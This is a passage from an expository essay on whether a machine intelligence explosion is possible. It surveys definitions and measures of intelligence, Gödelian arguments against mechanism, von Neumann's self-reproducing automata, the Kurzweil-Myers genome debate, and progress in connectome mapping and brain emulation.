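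Two other defects are worse for an engineer. The first is that no program can calculate K for every environment, which is why Legg and Hutter call their formula a definition and not a practical test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a test from it "is not straightforward". The second is that complex environments barely affect an agent's score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost completely on the simpler ones. An environment of 100 bits can add at most 2^(−100) to the total, which is less than 10^(−30). Designing computers is presumably a more complex task than that, so the one skill that an intelligence explosion needs would barely change an agent's score.

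### Skill and the speed of learning

Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thinks that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can "buy" as much of it as they like. They can build knowledge of a task into the program, or supply unlimited examples. A person who plays chess well must have learned it with a general ability to learn, since nobody is born knowing chess, but a chess program may have no such ability. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Simplified, each task contributes

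value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen set of tasks. Skill is how well the system performs after training. Priors are the relevant information it had at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it received during training. Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both began with priors of 0.1. If one needed experience of 0.3 and the other 0.7, the first gets 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 and the second 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75.

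Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test differs from the training. In Chollet's example, a program learns that the point −0.75 on a line has the label "false" and the point 0.15 has the label "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the test point −0.1, which should be labelled "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one would succeed. The more a successful program has to differ from the shortest one that fits the training, the greater the difficulty.

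Chollet openly requires whoever applies his formula to decide which tasks count and how much each is worth, a choice that Legg and Hutter tried to avoid. He argues that for now the tasks should be ones that matter to people. His quantities are lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. For practical use, he designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles meant to require only the knowledge people are born with, such as the fact that objects persist and can be counted.

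*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. For a Singularity, Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning is too strict in one respect. A machine that needed a vast number of examples to learn chip design would rate below a quick student, even if it designed better chips. Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want a system to perform a particular task. But an intelligence explosion would keep raising design problems that nobody had solved, and a machine that learned too slowly might get stuck on them.

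### Ten abilities and a percentage

The most detailed recent proposal is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), written by more than thirty researchers, including the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of current AI. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, the researchers use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of data on which mental abilities tend to go together in people. They divide intelligence into ten abilities worth 10% each, adapt human tests for each one, and add up the results. A score of 100% means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, which newer models have since overtaken.

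| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
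| Total | 27% | 57% |

The equal weights are a choice, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out. The psychological theory has an independent origin, it notes, but the weights and the adapted tests are later choices that their makers ought to disclose. If long-term memory storage counted double, with the other abilities sharing the remaining 80%, GPT-5 would get about 51%. If it didn't count at all, GPT-5 would get about 63%. The choice of abilities matters too. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory abilities that appear in a standard list of human ones. They say they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors or limbs.

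Yet no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 scored at least as well on every ability. The ranking in the toy case flipped only because each agent was better than the other at something. Arbitrary weights matter much less when a new system is at least as good at everything than when engineers have to trade one ability against another or decide what counts as finished.

A harder problem is that tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in machines. Legg and Hutter raised this objection in 2007 to an earlier proposal of this kind. We can assume that a person taking an intelligence test is not a bundle of separate programs, each written for one type of question. A machine could be such a bundle, and get a respectable score while being useless at everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues partly meet the objection by specifying kinds of task instead of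 a fixed list of questions, so that testers can keep inventing new questions. They also say that their score does not directly predict how much work machines will automate. A machine could, for example, lose marks for a poor sense of rhythm and still be a brilliant engineer.

### Objections to the whole enterprise

Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, object that definitions like Legg and Hutter's are too weak to describe even an insect. They say that Legg and Hutter's formula treats the environment as static, so it can't represent a predator that watches its prey and follows it through changing surroundings, and that nobody could use it to write down the pattern of rewards in a fruit fly's life. They also point out that programs trained on such rewards can't do what ants or termites do when they colonise a house. They prefer the roboticist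 Rodney Brooks's definition, which requires an intelligent machine to move around in dynamic environments and sense them well enough to maintain its life and reproduce.

The complaint about static environments seems mistaken. In Legg and Hutter's formula, each new observation can depend on everything the agent and the environment have done so far, so the prey can react to the predator. The failure of present programs to match termites doesn't count against the definition either, because the formula gives them a low score if they do badly in most environments. The remaining claim, about the fruit fly, depends on whether natural environments follow any law that a computer could simulate. Legg and Hutter assume that they do, and note that no known physical law is uncomputable. Landgrebe and Smith deny it, arguing that living things are complex systems. Their objection is more about mathematics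 and physics than about definitions.

Their preferred definition is also hard to use against a Singularity. A machine that designed better machines in a data centre, without ever moving around or reproducing, would not be intelligent in Brooks's sense, but it could still start an intelligence explosion. The stricter the definition of intelligence, the less plausible it is that a Singularity needs intelligent machines, which is the first step of the sceptic's argument.

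Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, has a more radical objection. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* She calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan". Different problems need different abilities, and some abilities interfere with each other. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but that flexibility makes them poor long-term planners. Gopnik thinks similar limits apply to machines.

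Her view is controversial among psychologists. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many researchers attribute this to a single underlying factor. If she is right, a single score such as 57% may not measure anything real, though the ten separate scores could still be informative. But her view doesn't make a Singularity impossible. Engineers could combine systems with different strengths, just as a university has both fast learners and careful planners without any one person having to be both.

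### When a measure becomes a target

Chollet wants his definition of intelligence to be a "useful North Star", by which he means a target clear enough to show researchers which way to go. He does not claim it is the "one true" definition. On this view, a definition can be wrong in places and still guide work.

The counter-argument is Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments try to use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. At first, a high score usually goes with the ability it stands for, because having the ability is the most common way to get one. But when builders try thousands of designs and keep whichever scores best, they select both for the ability and for any tricks that raise the score, which are often easier to find.

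Machine learning has many examples of programs that do well on a test without achieving its purpose. Chollet reports that the winning programs on Kaggle, a website that runs prediction contests, are often too specialised for the contest to be used on the real problem. The most successful entrants in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on a restricted Turing test, concentrated on faking human fallibility.

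Legg and Hutter saw the same danger and gave it as their reason for separating the definition from the test. They compare intelligence to randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular list of tests, somebody could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. So they define the ideal as strictly as they can and accept that every real test will fall short of it. This means an engineer can only work towards the tests, which can be tricked, rather than the ideal itself.

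Goodhart's law is a good reason to distrust a high score, especially on an old test, and to keep writing new tests. It does not show that abilities stop improving while scores go up. It also matters less the closer a measure is to what people want. A manufacturer can tune a chip to run one popular speed test unusually fast, but customers will find out when they run their own programs. Measures of general intelligence are much further from their goal, so a sceptic can reasonably say that nobody will know for sure when a machine has achieved general intelligence.

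### A test without a recipe

Even a perfect measure of intelligence would not be a method for building it. Legg and Hutter's definition comes closest to providing one, because it has a known best agent, which Hutter calls AIXI. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. This is a complete mathematical description of an agent with the highest possible score, but no computer can carry it out because it depends on K. Leike and Hutter show that a table of AIXI's first actions could score almost as well as AIXI if it covered enough steps. The formula does not penalize such a table, and it offers no guidance on what to build instead when memory is limited.

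The other definitions are no more helpful for building intelligence. Chollet says that the strategies by which the brain turns experience into skill are "effectively our end goal", but his formula treats them as a black box. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. Engineers can tell from that score what is missing, but not how to supply it. They could try to work out how a brain stores memories and copy the method, or try one design after another and see whether the score rises.

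## Can a mind understand itself well enough to make its equal?

Engineers would have to use their own brains to discover how a brain stores memories before they could copy the method. Several thinkers have argued that no mind could finish this kind of investigation, however much time it had. If they are right, people will never understand intelligence.

### Hayek and the sorting machine

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the argument in *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book on psychology that treats perception as classification. The nervous system sorts the events that reach it into kinds, as a listener sorts sounds into words, and explaining something is a more elaborate way of classifying it. Hayek claimed that anything that classifies must have a more complex structure than the things it classifies. For example, a machine that sorts apples as large or small, red or green, and ripe or unripe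 must be able to recognize all eight combinations of these properties, while each apple has only one. By this reasoning, a brain that explained a brain in full detail would have to be more complex than itself. According to *Beyond Complexity* (2011), Hayek's readers commonly take him to have shown that the mind can reach only an "explanation of the principle". Darwin's theory is one such explanation, since it shows how species arise but not which ones will.

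The apple machine does not really support the general claim. Three two-position switches have eight combinations of settings, which is enough to record any kind of apple. There is, however, a limit on storage. A device with a thousand switches would need all of them to record its own exact state, leaving none to do anything with the record. Similarly, no brain could keep a complete running picture of its own activity. But understanding something rarely requires such a complete picture. An engineer understands a memory chip with billions of cells if she knows how one cell works and how the cells are connected, and she can look up the rest.

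Hayek allowed that people who knew only the principle on which the brain works might build a machine that fully reproduced its action. He compared this to building a machine to calculate the answer to an unsolved problem, where the builder knows what conditions the answer will meet but not what the answer will be.

### Many minds, and ideas beyond all of them

People working together can also understand more than one brain can hold. In his preface, Hayek wrote that his subject needed someone equally competent as a psychologist, physiologist, logician, mathematician, physicist and philosopher, and he doubted anybody was. Probably nobody understands every part of an airliner either, yet companies build them, because each engineer needs to know only her own part and how it fits the others. Turing thought discovery works this way too. In a 1948 passage quoted in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge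 (to Turing)* (Sieg, 2020), he said that the search for new techniques is carried out "by the human community as a whole".

Sharing the work would not help if people lacked a necessary concept, just as a thousand rats would be no better at number theory than one. In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to something if the mind's ways of forming concepts could never produce the concept needed to understand it. He argued that people are closed to the explanation of consciousness. They can observe experiences only through introspection and brain cells only by studying the brain, and he thought neither source could supply a concept that connects the two. In his view, a natural explanation exists, but people cannot grasp it.

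McGinn's argument is about consciousness, but an intelligence explosion depends on what machines can do. Scientists can study how a brain recognises a face by comparing the brain's inputs with its outputs, and they already have partial explanations of vision and memory. A sceptic could suggest that people are incapable of understanding the rest, but would need an argument other than McGinn's to show it.

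### A thing that is its own simplest description

Von Neumann raised a different possibility in his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He started from a theorem by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who had shown that a network of idealised neurons can carry out any behaviour that somebody can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. Von Neumann asked whether engineers could always get a description of manageable length.

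He used the example of recognising triangles. It is easy to say how to recognise one with straight sides. But people also recognise triangles with curved or broken sides, or with only shading and no outline. As we extend the description to cover more of these, it becomes longer and its limits become less clear. Recognising triangles is also a tiny part of what he called visual analogy, the ability to see that one thing looks like another. The simplest way to define this ability might be to give the wiring diagram of the visual part of the brain. For things this complicated, he suggested, "a real object might constitute the simplest description of itself".

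Von Neumann said that some results in logic pointed the same way. Svozil (2016) cites the logician Kurt Gödel's related remark that no language can give a complete account of itself. This is because the languages logicians study cannot define which of their own sentences are true. A richer language can define this, though, so the remark is a reason to expect that people will need new concepts, but not that they will fail.

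If von Neumann was right, there is no short theory of intelligence comparable to Newton's laws, but intelligence could still be described at length. He said it would be "logical mysticism" to deny that words could describe any particular piece of behaviour. Engineers could copy the brain's wiring, if they were able to map it, or train a network and use its weights as the description. They have trained networks for image recognition, and these now recognise all sorts of triangles, although nobody has written the definition that von Neumann thought it might be futile to look for.

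His own view was closer to the sceptic's. In the same lecture he said that engineers were unlikely to build machines much more complex than those of 1948 without "a very advanced and subtle theory", and that building something as complex as the human nervous system without one was inconceivable. Large computers now have millions of times as many switches as the ones he knew. Their designers used a good deal of theory, especially about correcting errors, but they built them without the general theory of complicated machines that he had in mind.

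### Gödel's theorem and the claim that minds beat machines

The best-known argument from logic comes from two theorems about formal systems that Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so exact that a machine can check whether a proof obeys them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the first theorem is that any consistent system capable of a certain amount of arithmetic has some statements it can neither prove nor disprove.

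Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He could then write a statement of arithmetic, G, that in effect means "the system F cannot prove this statement". If F proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, because checking a proof is only arithmetic. That contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it cannot prove G. That is what G means, so G is true.

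The second theorem follows from formalizing this reasoning within F. F can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which a consistent F cannot do. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that Gödel's theorem shows the mind is not a machine. He reasoned that a computer which proves theorems is equivalent to a formal system, so for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a statement G that the machine cannot prove but that "we can see to be true". He concluded that no machine can do everything a mind can. Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate.

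The standard objection is that people see only that G is true *if F is consistent*, which F can also prove. To conclude that G is true, they would have to know that F is consistent, which can be extremely hard. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of ordinary arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture, added as an axiom. This system is consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true, and nobody knows whether it is.

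Lucas answered that people may fairly claim to be consistent, apart from their mistakes, because they must assume they are consistent to think at all. But assuming consistency is much weaker than proving it. The exception for mistakes is also a large one, and the same exception could be made for a machine. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, expected machines that closely imitated the human mind to make mistakes at times. If those mistakes made a machine inconsistent, Gödel's theorems would not apply to it.

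Lucas (1968) later explained in *Satan stultified* that he was offering a challenge, not a direct proof. If someone specifies a machine and claims it is equal to the mind, Lucas will derive a contradiction from that claim. Turing had anticipated this in 1950. According to Sieg, Turing granted that a person might score a small victory over one particular machine this way, but denied that anyone could beat all machines at once. Another problem with the challenge is that the person proposing the machines is only human, and may never think of one too complicated for Lucas to fault.

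In his 1994 version, Penrose imagines a mathematician who knows that she is the machine F and believes that everything she can prove is true. She can therefore see that F together with the statement "I am F" is a consistent system, and that this system's Gödel statement is true. But if she really is F, she should not be able to prove that statement, so she cannot know that she is F.

A mathematician's seemingly harmless belief that everything she can prove is true leads to a paradox even when no machine is involved. Benacerraf (1967) shows this in an appendix to *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, using the statement "I cannot prove this statement". If the mathematician could prove it, it would be true, so she could not prove it. Therefore she cannot prove it, which makes it true. But she has just proved it. Benacerraf admits that this paradox casts serious doubt on any argument that relies on the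 same principle, including his own.

### An equal that nobody could prove to be one

Benacerraf's own argument is a careful reconstruction of Lucas's, and its conclusion is the one that matters most here. It involves a particular machine whose program he can read, and three assumptions about it:

- Benacerraf can prove that the machine is capable of basic arithmetic.
- He can prove that everything the machine proves is something he can prove too.
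- The machine can prove everything that he can.

Together these lead to a contradiction, so at least one is false. Lucas rejects the third, but Benacerraf points out that one could just as well keep it and reject one of the others. The machine might be Lucas's equal even if Lucas couldn't prove what the argument needs him to prove about it. "If I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one," Benacerraf writes. (A Turing machine is the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer.) Even if somebody built a copy of that machine and gave Lucas its program, he might still be unable to tell that the program was his own.

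Gödel had expressed much the same view in a 1951 lecture. Koellner quotes him as saying that a finite rule might produce all the mathematics that people can find evident, but that people "could certainly never know it to be such" with mathematical certainty. In remarks published in 1974, he added that a machine equal to human mathematical intuition might even be "empirically discoverable". Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but he claimed to have proved only that either it does or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve. Avron (2020) names half a dozen logicians and philosophers who have criticised even this weaker claim.

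Later logicians made the possibility precise. Koellner describes a formal theory whose assumptions about what the mind can prove are very generous to Lucas's side. William Reinhardt showed that the theory is consistent with the mind being a machine, and Timothy Carlson showed that it is even consistent with the mind *knowing* that it is a machine. A contradiction arises only if the mind also knows which machine it is. Similarly, a person may know that one of her colleagues sent an anonymous card without knowing which one.

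This is a real limit on what engineers could prove. They could not write a program and then prove that it does exactly the mathematics of the human mind without error, but they could still write one that does. They could also arrive at one by training or trial and error, and a long record of correct and original proofs would then be good evidence that it equalled the mind. They would lack mathematical certainty about this, just as engineers lack mathematical certainty that a bridge will stand.

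The "mind" in these theorems is also idealised. Koellner stresses that it knows all the truths of elementary logic, most of which contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Any actual mathematician produces a finite number of theorems, so even if Lucas were right about the ideal mind, a machine could still outdo every mathematician who ever lives.

### Makers that contain their products

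An older and simpler argument for a ceiling is that a maker cannot produce more than it contains. In 1641 Descartes argued for the existence of God from a version of this principle, that a cause must have at least as much reality as its effect. Von Neumann stated a modern version and then refuted it. To build machine B, machine A seems to need a complete description of B, plus the parts that read the description and carry it out, which would make every machine simpler than its maker. But organisms have offspring as complex as themselves, and complexity has even increased over long periods of evolution.

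To find out what was wrong, von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce itself, given a supply of loose parts. It has three components:

- a builder, which makes any machine from a description of it;
- a copier, which duplicates any description;
- a controller, which runs the builder, then runs the copier, puts the copied description into the new machine and sets it free.

Somebody now writes a single description of all three components and puts it inside the machine. The builder makes three new components from the description, and the copier gives them a copy of it. The result is a complete second machine, which can do the same.

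It might seem that a complete description of the machine would have to include a description of the description, and so on for ever. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains how the design avoids this. The description covers only the three components, and the machine uses it in two ways, once as instructions to follow and once as plain text to copy. An English sentence can do the same:

Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

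Anyone who obeys this will write the same line again. Programmers use the same trick to write programs that print their own complete text.

A thing can contain everything needed to make its equal without understanding how that equal works. A bacterium, for example, carries the instructions for another bacterium and understands nothing. This example does not show that people can understand their own minds.

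Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build their equals or better. *From Idea to Reality* explains that he was interested in self-reproduction mainly as a way to get very complex machines that could solve practical problems.

### What no program can get out of itself

Von Neumann also noted that although his builder never changes, a more complex product presumably needs a longer description. Algorithmic information theory, developed in the 1960s, makes this precise and shows that the old principle about makers is partly right. The complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints it, which is the quantity K in Legg and Hutter's formula. If a 1,000-bit program prints a string without receiving any input, the string's complexity, measured in the same programming language,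 is at most 1,000 bits, because the program itself is one way to print it. A program without input therefore cannot print a string whose complexity exceeds the program's length.

Most long strings cannot be produced by a much shorter program. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits, but fewer than 2^999,990 programs shorter than 999,990 bits. So fewer than one in a thousand of these strings can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

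Unlike that program, people and learning machines take in information from outside. A program that reads a million bits can easily print a million complex ones. Engineers have libraries and laboratories, and language models learn from enormous amounts of text.

The theorem also doesn't apply to skill. A fairly short program, which would therefore have low complexity, could play perfect chess by working through every possible continuation, though it would be hopelessly slow.

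An early practical example is the draughts program that Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote in the 1950s. It judged positions by a weighted sum of features, such as which side had more pieces, and adjusted the weights by playing against a copy of itself. Samuel reported in 1959 that in eight or ten hours of machine time it could learn to play better than he did. Samuel did not know which weights led to wins, but the program learned this from the games. The rules of draughts already implied the answer, so playing added a great deal of computation but little information in the algorithmic sense. Samuel knew the rules but could not work out everything that followed from them.

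Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines can "transcend some of the limitations of their designers" and may therefore be both effective and dangerous. He accepted that people might eventually understand every part of a machine's behaviour, but warned that this could take about as long as the machine took to act, or longer, and by then it might be too late to stop it.

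Algorithmic information theory also poses a problem for sceptics who rely on von Neumann's suggestion that a brain may be its own simplest description. In the early 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that no consistent formal system can prove that a particular string's shortest description is longer than a certain limit, which is roughly set by the length of the system's own axioms and rules. The axioms that mathematicians normally use fit on a page or two. So even if the brain's wiring has no short description, nobody could prove that from those axioms.

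## Is the brain too complicated to copy?

Even if the brain's wiring has no short description, engineers might be able to measure and copy it without knowing how it produces intelligence. Sceptics answer that the brain contains too much detail for anyone ever to copy it in practice.

### Turing's Wager

In his 1950 paper, Turing mentioned a program he had written for the computer at Manchester University. When given a sixteen-digit number, it returned another within two seconds. The program used only 1,000 units of storage, but Turing defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the output for a number they had not tried.

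If a unit is one binary digit, 1,000 units can be filled in 2^1,000, or about 10^301, ways, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A sixteen-digit reply can carry about 53 bits, so around twenty replies could in principle give the investigator enough information to single out one program. But if the program scrambles its input thoroughly, as a good cipher does, nobody knows a much faster way to find the program than trying one candidate after another.

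In *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager* (2017), Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues extend the challenge to the brain. They describe it as a bet that an investigator would need at least a thousand years to work out the Manchester program. The brain must be harder, they argue, because it takes in tens of thousands of signals from the senses and does more complicated calculations with them than any single programmer could write. They grant that researchers can now measure activity inside the brain and that supercomputers can test thousands of predictions a second. But someone must still propose the equations to test, and there are unimaginably many candidates. Three of the most requested search terms in the Kymata Atlas, a Cambridge database of brain equations, are "morality", "consciousness" and "ego", none of which anyone has expressed as an equation.

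Turing drew a different conclusion from his program. He was answering critics who said that people cannot be machines because no complete set of rules governs what they do. The program showed that something can follow exact laws that no observer is likely to discover, so failing to find laws of human behaviour is poor evidence that there are none. Thwaites and colleagues close with his remark that we could never say "We have searched enough", but his full remark was that we could never say "We have searched enough. There are no such laws."

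Thwaites and colleagues admit that the wager makes modelling the brain slow rather than impossible. It also applies only to someone who has to recover the calculations by guessing. An engineer who could open the Manchester computer could copy the program's 1,000 units of storage into a second machine without learning what the program did. Trained networks also recognise faces well, although Thwaites and colleagues list face recognition among the things that are extremely difficult to describe mathematically. Training works there because a network that is slightly better at recognising faces gets a slightly better score, whereas a nearly correct guess at the key to a good cipher does no better than any other wrong guess.

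### The complexity brake and the size of the genome

Allen and Greaves, who argued only that a Singularity is a long way off, gave a different reason to expect slow progress. Each advance in neuroscience uncovers more that needs explaining, an effect they called the "complexity brake". They wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more" (reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their contrast with computers. An engineer who understands one of a computer's billions of identical transistors understands them all, whereas evolution has shaped every structure in the brain to do a particular thing.

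Kurzweil replied the same year that the brain can't contain that much separate design, because the design has to fit into the genome. The human genome has about three billion pairs of chemical letters. Each pair takes two bits to record, which makes 750 megabytes, or about 800 in Kurzweil's rounding. Much of this is repetition, and he estimates that it would compress to about 50 megabytes, a figure that Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) quotes from an earlier round of the dispute. He has also given other estimates, including 23 megabytes in an earlier essay, Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, and 30 to 100 megabytes in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*.

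A list of the brain's connections would be far longer than the genome, whichever of these figures is used. Kurzweil counts 100 trillion connections. Identifying which of some 86 billion neurons a connection leads to takes about 36 bits, so the list would take up roughly 450 million megabytes, nine million times the size of the compressed genome. He infers that most of the wiring must come from a few processes that start with some randomness and then organise themselves, and that the design is about a billion times simpler than the finished brain.

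The American biologist PZ Myers had already attacked this argument in 2010, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. He objected that a genome contains molecular tools and switches that make cells respond to their surroundings, not the design of a brain, which takes shape as billions of cells react to one another. His examples include RHEB, a protein only 184 units long, which would be about 12 bytes by Kurzweil's accounting. It activates one group of proteins and inhibits another, and biologists discovered this by experiment, not by reading the sequence. In a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), Myers added that one cannot work out how much information is in a piece of software by counting the transistors in the processor that runs it.

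Myers is right that 50 megabytes of genetic information does not limit how complex an adult brain can be. A program with no input cannot produce output more complex than itself, but a growing brain receives a great deal of input, first from the womb and then from the world. Kurzweil said he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. As Skepticblog points out, both men agree that reverse-engineering the brain requires examining it.

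The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, partly supports both Myers and Kurzweil. He agrees with Myers that the genome is not a wiring plan. The wiring is far too complex for the genome to list, so the genome must hold rules for growing it, a constraint Zador calls the "genomic bottleneck". These rules can still produce complex innate behavior. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own. A later paper, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, compares the genome to lossy compression, which keeps useful patterns and discards detail. So Kurzweil seems to be right that a newborn's brain grows from a fairly compact set of rules, provided that it grows in a normal environment.

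The rules may still be hard to understand. Turing's program occupied only 1,000 units of storage, while 50 megabytes is 400 million bits. A short set of rules can also take a lot of computation to run. A computer that grew a brain from its genome would have to simulate the chemistry of development in billions of cells. Part of that problem has become easier. Myers complained in 2010 that nobody could work out a protein's folded shape from its sequence, and ten years later DeepMind's program AlphaFold could do so accurately for many proteins. But a simulation of development would need much more than the shapes of proteins.

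### The emulation argument

All this assumes that somebody has to understand the brain, or at least how it grows. The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied to Allen that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, had put the same idea in the form of an argument:

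1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "before long" to mean within centuries. A nuclear war or a decision not to build such machines could prevent AI. He defines an emulation as a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

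The first premise is only that the brain consists of parts that obey laws. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus and Penrose could accept this, because they deny that the brain works like an ordinary computer, not that it is a physical mechanism. If the brain relies on an unusual quantum process, engineers could build a device that uses the same process. He measures intelligence purely by behaviour, which sets aside the objection that an emulation would have no real mind. The third premise then almost follows from the definition of emulation.

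Chalmers supports the second premise partly by claiming that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes. This may be true in principle, but a brain contains something like 10^26 atoms, and recording one byte about each would take thousands of times all the digital storage in the world. In practice, the smallest parts of an emulation would have to be larger things, such as neurons and the connections between them. Most of the disagreement about copying brains is about whether an emulation can leave out everything smaller, which is still an open question.

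If an emulation of that kind is feasible, the blueprint premise is false even if "understand" means having a theory of intelligence. The builders would need to know how neurons behave, but not why a hundred billion of them together can do physics. Allen and Greaves thought this view underestimated the work. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, their example was that a programmer with a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy could not simulate its flight without also knowing how the parts work together.

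### From slices to a simulation

The philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the steps of whole brain emulation in a 2008 report. In the first step, scanning, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into slices about a thousand times thinner than a sheet of paper, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. In the second, reconstruction, software follows every neuron from slice to slice and marks each synapse, the junction where one neuron passes signals to another. People then correct the software's mistakes to produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The last step, simulation, requires an equation for each neuron and a strength for each synapse so that a computer can calculate how activity spreads.

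Reconstruction has come a long way since the first connectome, as the main results show.

| Map | Year | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* | 1986 | 302 | about 7,600 |
| Brain of an adult fruit fly | 2024 | 139,255 | about 50 million |
| One cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex | 2025 | part of over 200,000 cells | about 500 million |
| Human brain, for comparison | not mapped | about 86 billion | about 100 trillion |

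From the worm to the fly, the number of neurons in the largest complete brain map grew about 460-fold, doubling every 4.3 years. The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's, so at the same pace its map would be finished around 2107. Two data points are too few for a reliable forecast, but the calculation shows roughly how far away a human map is. The amount of data would also be a burden. The images of the mouse sample fill about 1.6 petabytes, and a human brain has more than a million times the sample's volume.

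Almost forty years after John White and his colleagues in Cambridge published the worm's wiring, nobody has a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. OpenWorm, an international volunteer project, has been trying to build one since 2011. A 2014 paper on the project, *OpenWorm*, discusses judging its models with a version of the Turing test, which a model would pass if observers couldn't tell its behaviour from a real worm's. In 2024 a group in Beijing published a more detailed model, which wriggles towards food in a simulated body but includes only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons.

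Larger projects have promised more than they could deliver. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that scientists could build a human brain in ten years. The European Commission awarded his Human Brain Project €1 billion in 2013. Thwaites and colleagues report that widespread criticism from scientists forced the project to scale back. It ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain.

Research on flies has been more encouraging for supporters of emulation. In 2024 Philip Shiu and his colleagues built a computer model of the whole fly brain from its connectome. They used the same simple equation for every neuron, so the neurons differed only in their connections and in whether they excited or inhibited their neighbours. When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons would respond and which ones a fly needs to start feeding.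 If every structure had its own special job, as Allen and Greaves suggest, there would be little reason to expect such a crude model to work.

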